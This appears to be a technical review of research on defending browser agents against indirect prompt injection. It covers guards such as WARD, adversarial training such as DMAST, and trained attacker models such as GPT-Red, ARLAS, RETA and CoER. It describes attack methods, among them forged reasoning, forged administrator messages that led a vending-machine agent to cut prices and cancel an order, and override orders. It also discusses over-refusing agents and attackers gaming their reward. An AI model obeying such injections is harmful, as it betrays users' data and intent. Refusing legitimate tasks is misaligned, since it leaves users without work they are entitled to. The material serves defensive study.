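The BrowseSafe detector caught 84.1% of attacks in its makers' own test but scored only 19.4% in WARD's. It reads only HTML, and some of WARD's test attacks appear only in the screenshot. It caught none of the pop-ups, which are also only in the screenshot, and nearly all the EIA attacks, which are only in the HTML. Much of the gap therefore exists because the detector can't read screenshots. This doesn't explain all of it, because the detector also missed every attack in VPI-Bench, and some of those appear in both the HTML and the screenshot.

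WARD's own test set uses new sites but the same method of writing injections as the training set, so the other four tests are better evidence. Even in those tests, small differences in set-up can change the results. WebAgentGuard caught 87.6% of the VPI-Bench attacks when Chen and colleagues introduced it, but 78.1% in the WARD paper, although the two papers share several authors.

Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote WARD's training injections and explanations, did almost as well as WARD despite having no special training. WARD's advantage over such models is mostly speed. It takes about 2.2 seconds per page, less than any of the agents the researchers timed, so it can finish before the agent acts.

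Both parts of the training set contributed. A guard trained only on the real pages with overlays caught 76.5% of the VPI-Bench attacks, and one trained only on the coded platforms caught 81.2% of the pop-ups. A guard trained on both caught 98.7% of the VPI-Bench attacks and 99.7% of the pop-ups before the later stages.

WARD rarely raised false alarms. Its scores on its own test set imply that the smaller version flagged 14 of the 1,500 benign pages, or 0.9%. On 7,605 steps that an ordinary agent took in WebArena, it flagged 0.26%, while WebAgentGuard flagged 13.1%. Stopping the agent at each alarm would have lowered task completion by 0.4 percentage points with WARD and 7.9 with WebAgentGuard. The researchers assumed that every WebArena page was harmless.

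WebAgentGuard raised false alarms, but it doesn't seem to have simply learned to flag every insertion, even though its training pages contained inserted instructions only when the instructions were malicious. Its scores imply that it flagged only about 19 of WARD's 1,500 benign test pages, most of which should contain a harmless insertion, according to the method. It had the most trouble on WebArena's copies of GitLab and Reddit, where people write a great deal of text, some of it instructions.

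One attack that WARD missed was of a kind its training does not cover. The user wanted the first ten used city bikes under €200 in Berlin from the classified-ads site Kleinanzeigen. The attacker added a "smart search" box with ten made-up listings in exactly the requested format. The box looked like part of the site and did not order the agent to do anything. The researchers point out that a guard strict enough to catch this attack would also flag many genuine summaries and recommendations.

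### DMAST: an agent trained to act as if nothing had happened

*Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST; Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent instead of a guard. The attacker tries to get the agent to reveal invented personal data, such as a password or card number. It writes HTML, chooses where to insert it in the page's structure, and may add styling. The browser then renders the page again, so the fake form or warning appears in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. This gives the attacker more control over the page than a reviewer or advertiser would have, closer to that of the site's operator.

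#### Text against images

The researchers first tested which of the two views is more dangerous. They ran an untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 125 short browser exercises from MiniWoB++, eight times each. The attacker did the same thing every time, but the agent received the altered version of only one view, both views or neither.

| What the attacker altered | Tasks completed safely | Data revealed |
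|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% | Not applicable |
| Accessibility tree only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

All three attacks disrupted the task equally, but those in the screenshot stole more data. The researchers suggest that safety training has concentrated on text. However, the 34.4% may include cases where the agent typed a password into one of the site's real fields. The agent operates elements by their labels in the tree, and the fake form has no label there when only the screenshot changes. The program that checks for leaks searches the agent's actions for the private data, so it would count a password typed into any field.

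#### Reasoning that never mentions the attack

In the first of three training stages, the 27-billion-parameter model plays both agent and attacker, and a 12-billion-parameter model learns to imitate its successful runs in both roles.

The second stage teaches the model to take the same action on an attacked page that the larger model took on the clean version. The larger model first completes tasks on clean pages, and the researchers save every step. They then have the larger model add an attack to each saved page. Because the correct action stays the same, nobody has to decide what a good reaction to the attack would be. In the kettle shop, if the next step on the clean page was to read the returns panel, that is also the answer on the attacked page.

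The old reasoning no longer fits the altered page, so a model that can see both the original and the altered page writes new reasoning. In three to five sentences, the new reasoning has to restate the goal, name the elements the task needs and arrive at the known action. It may not mention the attack or call anything suspicious. The idea is that an agent won't be distracted if it thinks only about its task. After filtering, this stage had 2,997 steps for the attacker and, for the agent, 2,704 attacked steps and 2,863 clean ones. The clean steps keep the agent from becoming overcautious.

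#### A reward with three outcomes

In the third stage, the smaller model plays against itself. Each run has one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, data safe | +1 | −1 |
| Task failed, data safe | −1 | −1 |
| Data revealed | −1 | +1 |

The researchers describe this as a zero-sum game, although both sides lose when the agent fails without revealing anything. The middle row keeps the agent from earning a good score by doing nothing, but it also means that failing safely scores no better than giving the data away. Training compares 16 attempts at the same task. If the agent reveals the password in some attempts, stops in time in others, and never finishes the task, all 16 score −1 and the model learns nothing from the difference. The researchers avoid many such groups by using only tasks that the agent completes more than 20% of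 the time without an attack.

#### Results

The smaller model was tested on 28 new MiniWoB++ tasks and on 100 VisualWebArena tasks, which are more realistic. VisualWebArena is a version of WebArena whose tasks depend on images. The larger model served as the attacker throughout.

| Model | MiniWoB++: data revealed | MiniWoB++: completed | VisualWebArena: data revealed | VisualWebArena: completed |
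|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| After task-focused reasoning | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Untrained, with a security prompt | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Fully trained, with a security prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

The fall in attacker success on VisualWebArena, from 41.2% to 21.4%, is too large to be due to chance. The rise in completion from 6.2% to 10.2% could be due to chance, because it amounts to only about four tasks and each figure has a standard error of two to three points. On MiniWoB++, which had many more runs, both improvements are clear.

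A written warning to the untrained model prevented more leaks than training did. The researchers argue that the warning made the agent refuse to act, citing a fall in task completion to 3.1% on VisualWebArena. But that fall amounts to about three tasks, and completion on MiniWoB++ rose slightly. The stronger argument for DMAST is that the trained model with the same warning leaked the least and, on MiniWoB++, completed far more tasks than the untrained model with the warning.

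The need for the reasoning stage is less certain. When the researchers skipped it and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model revealed data in 11.2% of runs and completed 23.8% of MiniWoB++ tasks, compared with 10.8% and 25.7% for the full method. These differences are within the margin of error.

### Should the agent mention the injection?

Training the model to ignore the injection without mentioning it is simple, because the right answer is the same as on the clean version of the page. It also spares the user a warning about something that did no harm. But the user never learns that someone planted instructions in the kettle's reviews, and may later open the same page with an agent that is more likely to follow them. People who read the agent's reasoning also can't tell whether it recognized the attack or missed it.

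Training a model to disregard injections may also make it worse at reporting them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave two models 4,300 emails with injections from the LLMail-Inject contest and told them to summarize the emails and flag anything suspicious. An ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of the injections, while the version with SecAlign training flagged 54.6%. Neither sent any of the emails the attackers wanted, so in this test the training reduced reporting without preventing any attacks. This is only one pair of models, but one would expect less reporting from a model taught to answer as though the injection weren't there.

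A test's definition of success can also favour agents that stay silent about an injection or agents that tell the user. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, most attacks had to leave no sign in the agent's reply to succeed, so an agent that changed the delivery address but told the user about the suspicious review would have defeated such an attack. Under DMAST's reward, the agent would earn nothing for mentioning the review.

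The two aims don't have to conflict. The target answer for the attacked kettle page could be "30 days" plus a sentence saying that one of the reviews contains instructions for AI agents, and the target for the clean twin just "30 days". The agent would take the same actions on both pages. None of the methods above trains an agent this way. A developer could also train the agent only to finish the task and leave the reporting to a guard such as WARD, which already writes down the attacker's goal.

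### Pages with no obvious right answer

#### A site's own instructions

Every task in AgentDyn depends on at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. When there was no attack, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks without a detector, 10.0% with PIGuard, and none with ProtectAI's detector. With either detector, attacks almost never succeeded, because the agent could hardly do anything.

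Written labelling rules do not settle such cases. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives its monitor a list of things that count as an injection, including a request unrelated to the user's task and a link that redirects the user to an outside source. The first rule counts WebAgentGuard's inserted requests as attacks, even though they are harmless in themselves. The second might also count a link from the kettle's page to the manufacturer's manual.

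Li and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by considering who wrote the text. They criticize an AgentDojo task in which the attack is in the main text of an honest person's own website, because a defence has no way to determine whether the owner intended it. In AgentDyn, web-page attacks appear only in an advertising banner, which outsiders can buy. That makes the labels clearer, but a model trained on such pages might learn to treat everything the site's owner writes as trustworthy, even though site operators planted most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found.

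#### A user who has delegated authority

The same email can require opposite answers, depending on what the user asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause. One version claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, and the other merely mentions that an automatic reply would be fine. They paired each email with two user requests. The assistant should send a reply if the user asked it to reply and confirm receipt, but not if the user asked only for a summary.

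Two detectors from Meta, which saw only the emails, could barely tell the versions apart. Their AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was between 0.43 and 0.59. The agents knew what the user had asked for but still made many mistakes:

| User's request | Ordinary Llama model sent a reply | SecAlign-trained model sent a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
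| Summary only, email that claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply requested, either email | Over 97% | Over 99% |

Claiming permission made little difference. Both models often replied when the user had asked only for a summary, and the one trained to resist injections did so more often. The labels are open to some dispute, because the system instructions also allowed actions that match a verifiable company policy, and some of the emails cite one. Even so, training records that always mark a request in an email as an attack would be wrong when the user asked for a reply. The developer should include the same email twice, once with a user who asks for a summary and once with a user who asks for a reply.

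Some labels depend on facts that the agent cannot check. If an email states that the head of department has approved a refund, the right answer depends on whether that is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking honest requests, because an attacker can always invent circumstances that would make the action appropriate. This suggests that, besides obeying or ignoring an instruction, the model could be taught to check with the user or look for evidence elsewhere.

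#### An injection that makes the task impossible

An attacker who controls the kettle page could cover the returns panel or replace the 30 days with a false figure. The action that is correct on the clean page would then be unavailable or lead to a wrong answer. The best the agent can do is look elsewhere on the site and, if that fails, tell the user it couldn't find a reliable answer.

DMAST and ToolHazard give different rewards to an agent that completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's. DMAST gives it −1, the same as an agent that reveals the password. ToolHazard subtracts the attacker's score from the user's, so this agent gets 0, and one that completes only the attacker's task gets −1.

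ToolHazard's rule seems more sensible for impossible tasks, but it can teach a weak agent to give up. DMAST's untrained model completed 14.0% of its MiniWoB++ runs and leaked data in 18.9%. If each run scored +1 for a completed task, 0 for a safe failure and −1 for a leak, the model's average score would be 0.140 − 0.189 = −0.049, and it could raise that to 0 by refusing every task. After training, its average would be 0.257 − 0.108 = 0.149, so refusing every task would lower its score. A developer could therefore start with DMAST's reward and stop punishing safe failures once the agent completes tasks more often than it leaks data.

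## How do trained attacker models write the injections?

A fixed set of injections becomes less useful as the agent learns to resist them, so the developer needs new ones that still work. An attacker model can write these, and it writes better ones if it has been trained to.

### From prompted writers to trained ones

The simplest attacker is an ordinary language model with a prompt. WARD uses one, and its weights never change. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, described the trade-off between prompting and training. A prompted model writes varied attacks, but few work. A model trained with a reward for each success writes attacks that work, but they soon become nearly identical because the reward doesn't favor new ones.

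OpenAI researchers divided the job in two. They first had a language model generate many goals, such as getting the target to mention that the user has won a car. Each goal came with a yes-or-no question for a judging model, and the attacker's reward was the probability that the judge assigned to "yes". Earlier work had used a single toxic-text classifier as the judge, which doesn't work for injections because an injection can contain any request.

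They then trained the attacker to write several attacks in a row for the same goal, rewarding each one for working and for differing from the previous ones. They measured difference by style and tactics, so changing only the subject would earn little. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first automated method for finding indirect injections. But the target only had to write a reply, so the attacker never had to steer an agent through a series of actions.

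### The Atlas attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI announced the attacker model behind the resignation letter in the first section. It could lead the Atlas browser agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning because success in such tasks becomes clear only at the end.

The attacker can test an injection before submitting it. While it is still reasoning, it sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tests it again, several times if necessary. Outside attackers get less information, since OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

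OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks it found, giving priority to those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. Some of the attacks used strategies the company's human testers had not found. OpenAI's announcement gave no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agent improved.

Liu et al. (2025) argued that when chatbot developers first train an attacker and then repair the chatbot, the attacker tends to specialize in weaknesses that no longer exist. They proposed training both sides at the same time. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender, which is called self-play. DMAST applies the same idea to browser tasks.

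### GPT-Red

OpenAI scaled up self-play with GPT-Red, an attacker model it described in July 2026. Training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent GPT-5 models. According to *GPT-Red*, it was the largest safety training run yet documented.

#### The training loop

Each round of training has seven steps, which the kettle shop can illustrate:

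1. The software picks a task, a set of files and one of several defender models. Here, the user wants to know the kettle's return period.
2. It picks a place for the injection, such as the third review, and a goal, such as changing the delivery address. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the review.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits one. The software discards the trial runs.
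4. Automatic checks decide whether the submission is valid. An invalid one earns 0.
5. The software puts the injection into the review and lets the defender continue from there.
6. Programs or judging models score the result. The attacker succeeds if the address changes, and the defender succeeds if it leaves the address alone and answers "30 days".
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

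In the third step, the attacker works much like a programmer, saving drafts as files, editing them, and writing code to test many variants at once. A trial can return the defender's actions, the probability of each token the defender wrote, and comments from judging models, so the attacker can tell when a failed draft nearly succeeded. When OpenAI tested this method with an attacker that had no special training, revising drafts in sequence worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker had many tries.

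#### What the attacker may edit

In each of OpenAI's reused agent tasks, the attacker may change a single tool response or a small set of unprotected files:

| Kind of task | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| Email and calendar | One email body or event description |
| Calls to other software | One result that may contain outside text |
| Coding | Selected files, or one tool result |
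| Screenshots | A marked-off part of the page, such as a banner or a block of comments |

For screenshots, the attacker must submit a finished picture, which it makes with an image generator. The banner or comment block is chosen in advance, so the attacker can't cover the whole screen with a warning.

GPT-Red also trained on two other kinds of attack. In a direct injection, the attacker writes a message in the conversation itself to override higher-ranking instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to make the model produce harmful content. Several of OpenAI's best results are for direct injections, which are less relevant to an agent that reads web pages.

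#### Why one defender is not enough

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a problem known as mode collapse that Beutel and colleagues had described. Such attacks are poor training data because the defender trains on the same trick over and over.

OpenAI's solution was to use many defenders with different strengths. An attack that beats one may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it uses its trial runs to find each defender's weakness. To check whether it tailored its attacks this way, the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders with frozen weights and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often worked on only some of the others, so the attacker had tailored them at least in part. The test doesn't show how many strategies the attacker would use against any one defender. For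 that, OpenAI relies on its researchers' impression of the examples.

It also helps to keep training the defenders. Attackers trained against fixed defenders did well against those models but worse against new ones, and they were more likely to end up using a single strategy.

#### Trained against frozen attackers

OpenAI tested whether a trained attacker produces a better defender than a prompted one. The controlled experiment used a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender and compared three attackers. One was a frozen model with a prompt, another was a frozen model that could also make trial runs, and the third learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when it trained against the self-play attacker.

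This is better evidence for attacker training than a comparison between product releases, which differ in many other ways. But the experiment used direct injections in fairly simple exercises, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the result may not be as strong for an agent on a shop's website.

During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Plain orders to ignore previous instructions appeared early, while forged reasoning, in which the injected text imitates the defender's reasoning, emerged only later.

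#### Attacks on other systems

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the scenarios from the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* According to OpenAI's post on *GPT-Red*, the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

Not all of that gap comes from attacker training. GPT-5.5, with no such training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could make trial runs. OpenAI also cautions that people may find kinds of attack GPT-Red would not generate.

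GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed the attack on a close simulation of the system, then used it on the real agent, forging signs that the message came from an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order.

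#### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training, and GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play. OpenAI measured how often each attack worked against a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each kind of task and all of the agentic coding tasks.

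| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, held-out datasets and held-out coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% in every test, and 89% in the best |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.05% succeeded |

The results in the top row best show whether the training carries over to new material, and they are by far the weakest. GPT-5.6 failed at least 11% of the time in every one of these tests, though OpenAI attributes some failures to ambiguous tasks and scoring errors.

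Training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones makes the test hard, but the same attacker wrote both sets. The two sets probably share many strategies, so the test measures resistance to better versions of familiar attacks. The human attacks are more independent, but the people who wrote them were targeting older models and had no chance to revise them for GPT-5.6.

These tests also can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because OpenAI did not report results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Comparisons with earlier models don't isolate it either, since several of those models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. This training began with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's post. The clearest improvement is against forged reasoning attacks. In a direct-injection test, GPT-5.1, which had no such training, resisted 5.2%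 of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

OpenAI says robustness is still far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns, and on jailbreaks. The gaps in image and multi-turn training matter for browser agents, which often work from screenshots and may visit several hostile pages during one task.

### Three smaller systems

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent its use in real attacks, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. Three research groups have trained attackers with open models and published more detail. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ARLAS, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RETA. The most recent paper is *CoER* (Zhang,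 Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

| | ARLAS | RETA | CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker trains against | The newest agent | A frozen model with no defence | New and old agents |
| The agent trains against | Every attacker version so far | Stored attacks | New and old attackers, and some fixed injections |
| Attacker training | Repeated, alongside the agent | Once, before the agent | Repeated, alongside the agent |
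| Demonstrations for the agent | From larger models, before reinforcement learning | Repaired runs, before reinforcement learning | From stronger models, after reinforcement learning |

#### ARLAS: keeping old attackers

ARLAS trains an agent on short browser tasks. The agent reads the accessibility tree. It also has invented personal data, such as a password, which the attacker tries to make it reveal. The attacker adds a new injection at every step. ARLAS uses the same rewards as DMAST.

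ARLAS pairs the agent with a randomly chosen version of the attacker from any point in training. If the agent faced only the newest attacker, the two could cycle indefinitely between the same attacks and defences. For example, once the agent learns to resist flattery, the attacker may switch to threats. The agent may then forget how to resist flattery while learning to resist threats, and the attacker can switch back. The attacker always faces the newest agent, so it gets no reward for attacks that work only on older ones.

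On new browser tasks, the ARLAS agent was the safest of those that the researchers compared. They also tested it on AgentDojo, with these results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Training | Attacks succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Tasks only, no attacker | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Newest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG, an earlier method | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |

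The improvement over the untrained model is less than one point. The attacks rarely worked on that model, which left little room to improve. Wang and colleagues conclude that the old attackers are critical, because the version without them did no better than the untrained model. But SPAG doesn't keep old attackers either, and it did as well as ARLAS. SPAG also has a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't show whether the old attackers are critical.

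Hashmi and colleagues keep old injections instead of old attacker models, and rerun those injections on the current agent to see which still work. This takes less storage, but unlike an old attacker model, a stored injection cannot adapt to a new page.

#### RETA: rewarding new strategies

He et al. first showed that a trained attacker can produce bad training data. They trained an attacker against Qwen3-4B, rewarding it only when its injections succeeded, and most of its injections followed two templates. They then trained Qwen3-4B on these injections and a set of fixed ones. Afterwards, Qwen3-4B followed 30.7% of the injections from a family it had not seen in training, up from 25.7% before.

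RETA tries to prevent this by paying the attacker for new strategies. A language model writes a short description of the strategy behind each injection, and another model turns the description into a vector. Every 50 training steps, the software looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce the stored descriptions. It does this by minimizing

½‖X − VA‖² + α‖A‖₁

Each column of X is a stored description, each column of V is a basic strategy, and A gives the weight of each basic strategy in each description. The last term keeps most of the entries in A at zero, so each description combines only a few basic strategies.

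When the attacker writes a new injection, a judging model gives a score s from 1 to 5 for how well the basic strategies explain it. The reward for novelty is

r = 1 − (s − 1)/4

A strategy earns 0 if it is fully familiar and 1 if it is unexplained. The comparison uses descriptions of strategies, so a paraphrase of an old injection should earn little. Successful injections with a score of 1 or 2 go into the store, and the attacker earns less for repeating them.

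The benefit of the novelty reward is less clear. The researchers trained fresh agents on the attacks from five successive periods and tested each on a separate family of injections. Between the first period and the last, attack success fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The two runs started so far apart that the difference in trend is hard to interpret, and they finished only five points apart.

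The attacker trains only once, against a model with no defence, and all its successful injections become training data. The agent then earns separate rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, finishing the user's task, and reasoning properly. In its reasoning, the agent has to point out any text meant to redirect it and justify its next action from the user's request alone. Under DMAST, by contrast, the agent must not mention the attack in its reasoning.

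He and colleagues trained on AgentDyn tasks and tested on 40 AgentDojo cases with six adaptive attacks:

| Model | Attacks succeeded: Qwen3-4B | Tasks completed: Qwen3-4B | Attacks succeeded: Llama 3.1 8B | Tasks completed: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 47.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 5.0% | 47.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 3.8% | 49.2% |

Six attacks on each of 40 cases make 240 runs per model. On Llama, 9 attacks succeeded against RETA and 12 against Meta-SecAlign, a difference that could be chance. RETA's advantage on Qwen is clear, but Meta-SecAlign completed far more of the users' tasks on that model.

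Most of Qwen's gain in robustness came from training on the attacker model's injections. After training on fixed injections alone, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 50% of the 40 cases. Training on the attacker model's injections cut this to 17.5%, and the full method cut it to 7.5%.

In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted but carried it out anyway. In others, it rejected facts because they came from an outside source, even though the user needed them. An agent with this second problem might distrust the returns panel in the kettle shop.

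#### CoER: adding demonstrations

CoER's attacker can plant several injections during one task, adapting each to what the agent did after the last. It sees the agent's actions but not its private reasoning. Against the untrained agent, one trained attacker succeeded in 28.6% of cases when limited to a single injection and in 42.1% with no limit.

The attacker and the agent both start from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker first imitates successful attacks by larger models, and then the two train together. The newest attacker faces the newest agent in 40% of the attacked runs, an old attacker faces the newest agent in 25%, and the newest attacker faces an old agent in another 25%. The remaining 10% use fixed injections.

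The agent earns 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing safely, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The score for a safe failure falls between DMAST's and ToolHazard's. If the agent finishes safely with probability S and the attack succeeds with probability A, the average reward is

1.2S − 0.8A − 0.2

An agent that refuses everything scores −0.2, so trying scores higher whenever S is more than two thirds of A. The untrained agent already meets this condition, with S at 39.6% and A at 41.3%, so training does not push it toward refusing everything.

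After this stage, Zhang and colleagues set the trained attackers on two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept runs in which the stronger model finished the task and resisted the attack, and added some in which no attack occurred. They then fine-tuned the agent on the resulting 5,760 demonstrations. The table gives average results over 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker:

| Training | Attacks succeeded | Tasks completed safely |
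|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed injections | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against the newest attacker | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Against new and old attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Keeping old opponents lowered attack success by only about two points. The demonstrations lowered it by more than 25. To find out why they worked so well, the researchers varied the agent's starting point and the attacks that the stronger models faced while recording the demonstrations. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded:

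| Attacks during the demonstrations | Starting from the untrained agent | Starting from the agent trained against attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Trained attackers | 6.0% | 0.3% |

The trained attackers helped prepare the agent and produce better demonstrations. But an agent that only copied stronger models under fixed injections fell for 15.0% of the attacks, compared with 25.8% for one trained by reinforcement learning against trained attackers. GLM-5.2, one of the stronger models, fell for just 0.4%. With CoER, the agent therefore learns resistance that the stronger models already had, and a company training the most robust model available would have no more robust model to copy.

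CoER's results also depend on the attacker. When the researchers continued training an attacker against the finished agent, its success rate peaked at 0.6%. But on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the success rate was 37.4% against the untrained agent, 15.8% before the demonstrations and 14.1% against the finished agent, so the demonstrations made little difference there. AgentLAB also has different attack goals, so the change of attacker may not fully explain the higher success rate. The researchers acknowledge that their attacker shares the agent's base model and that other attackers could expose weaknesses it misses.

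### How an attacker can cheat

An attacker model will use any access that the training software gives it. If it could edit everything the agent reads, it could rewrite the user's request to ask for the same change of delivery address that the attack is meant to cause. The agent would be right to change the address, but the software would record a successful attack, and training would penalise the agent for obeying its user. The attacker could also rewrite text that only the shop could write, and the agent would then train against attacks it would rarely face in real use.

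Each system limits the attacker differently:

| System | What the attacker can change | What remains unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | One region chosen in advance | It can see more of the defender's response than most outsiders could |
| ARLAS | Added text on a random line of the page | The line may belong to the site's owner |
| RETA | Text in the results of the agent's tools | Its reward checks only whether the attack worked |
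| CoER | A marked placeholder in a tool's result | It receives the exact actions that count as success |

GPT-Red has the most thorough checks. The attacker may not touch protected files, such as those where users leave standing instructions for a coding agent. Programs and language models also check things such as the submission's length and whether it matches the format of the tool's normal output. OpenAI considers these checks highly effective based on inspecting examples, but it gives no error rate.

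ARLAS's attacker cannot delete or rewrite anything, which protects the facts the user needs. But its injection goes at a random line in the accessibility tree, which could be in the middle of the returns panel, where no reviewer can write. CoER avoids this by marking the places in advance with placeholders. Its software replaces only the placeholder, and inserts nothing if the attacker's answer is empty or in the wrong format.

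An attacker can still exploit the scoring when its edits are limited. In OpenAI's training on direct injections, attackers often found harmless requests that broke a rule only on a technicality. In one example, the rules banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. A defender trained on many such cases might learn to refuse requests to answer in Chinese.

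The limits can also be too narrow. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has its attacker construct whole tasks to cover more dangers than injections. A browser agent needs some of that breadth too. If the attacker may write only in reviews, the agent never practises against a dishonest site operator. A developer could let the attacker control a review in most tasks, an advertisement in others and a whole page in a few, as long as each record states who the attacker is supposed to be and the user's task is still possible.

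## Does randomizing web pages work as randomizing simulations did for robots?

An attacker model keeps changing the injection, but the page around it may look the same in thousands of training examples. Developers can also vary the page at random, including its layout, colours, brand and language. Roboticists call this domain randomization, and robots trained this way in simulation have then worked in a real room. For web pages, it is a sensible way to stop a model from relying on colour or position. It protects much less against attackers, because they don't choose their pages at random.

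### Robots trained on unrealistic images

A network trained on simulated images often fails on real ones because the lighting and surfaces look different. One solution is to make the simulator more realistic. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, instead made it less realistic and more varied. They trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, they randomly chose the textures (plain colours, gradients and checker patterns), the lights, the camera angle, the position of the object, and up to ten distractor objects. The idea was that, with enough variation, the real world would look to the network like one more version of the simulator.

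The networks located objects in 480 webcam images to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The researchers then left out parts of the randomization. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Without distractor objects in training, the average error on real images rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm when the object was alone, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when other objects were on the table. Varying one feature evidently doesn't make up for leaving out another. A browser agent trained on 1,000 colour schemes may still do poorly on a page full of advertisements.

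### The average page and the worst page

Domain randomization looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that does best on average. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots*, a 2023 robotics paper, gives the objective in a form that shortens to

π* = arg max_π E_ξ∼p [J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one random choice of simulator settings, such as friction and mass, p is the distribution they come from, and J(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π can expect under those settings. Worst-case training has a different objective:

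π* = arg max_π min_ξ J(π, ξ)

Domain randomization and worst-case training can favour different agents. Suppose a developer samples evenly from the 1,260 combinations of aim, carrier, visibility and wording counted earlier. Agent A finishes the user's task safely on all but one, where it always obeys the injection. Agent B finishes safely 95% of the time on every combination. Domain randomization favours Agent A, which averages 99.9%, but worst-case training favours Agent B because Agent A's worst score is 0%.

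Average performance across simulated conditions is often a reasonable target for a robot, because conditions such as friction aren't chosen to make it fail. An attacker, however, can find the one combination of page and injection that works on a particular web agent and use it every time.

### Widening the ranges as the robot improves

Somebody has to decide how much to vary each setting. If the ranges are too narrow, the robot fails outside the simulator, and if they are too wide from the start, it learns slowly or not at all. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice at OpenAI:

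1. Training starts with a single value for each setting, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The software picks one setting, moves it to the upper or lower end of its current range, and draws the others at random.
3. It measures how well the robot does over a number of such runs.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, the software widens the range at that end by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it narrows the range.

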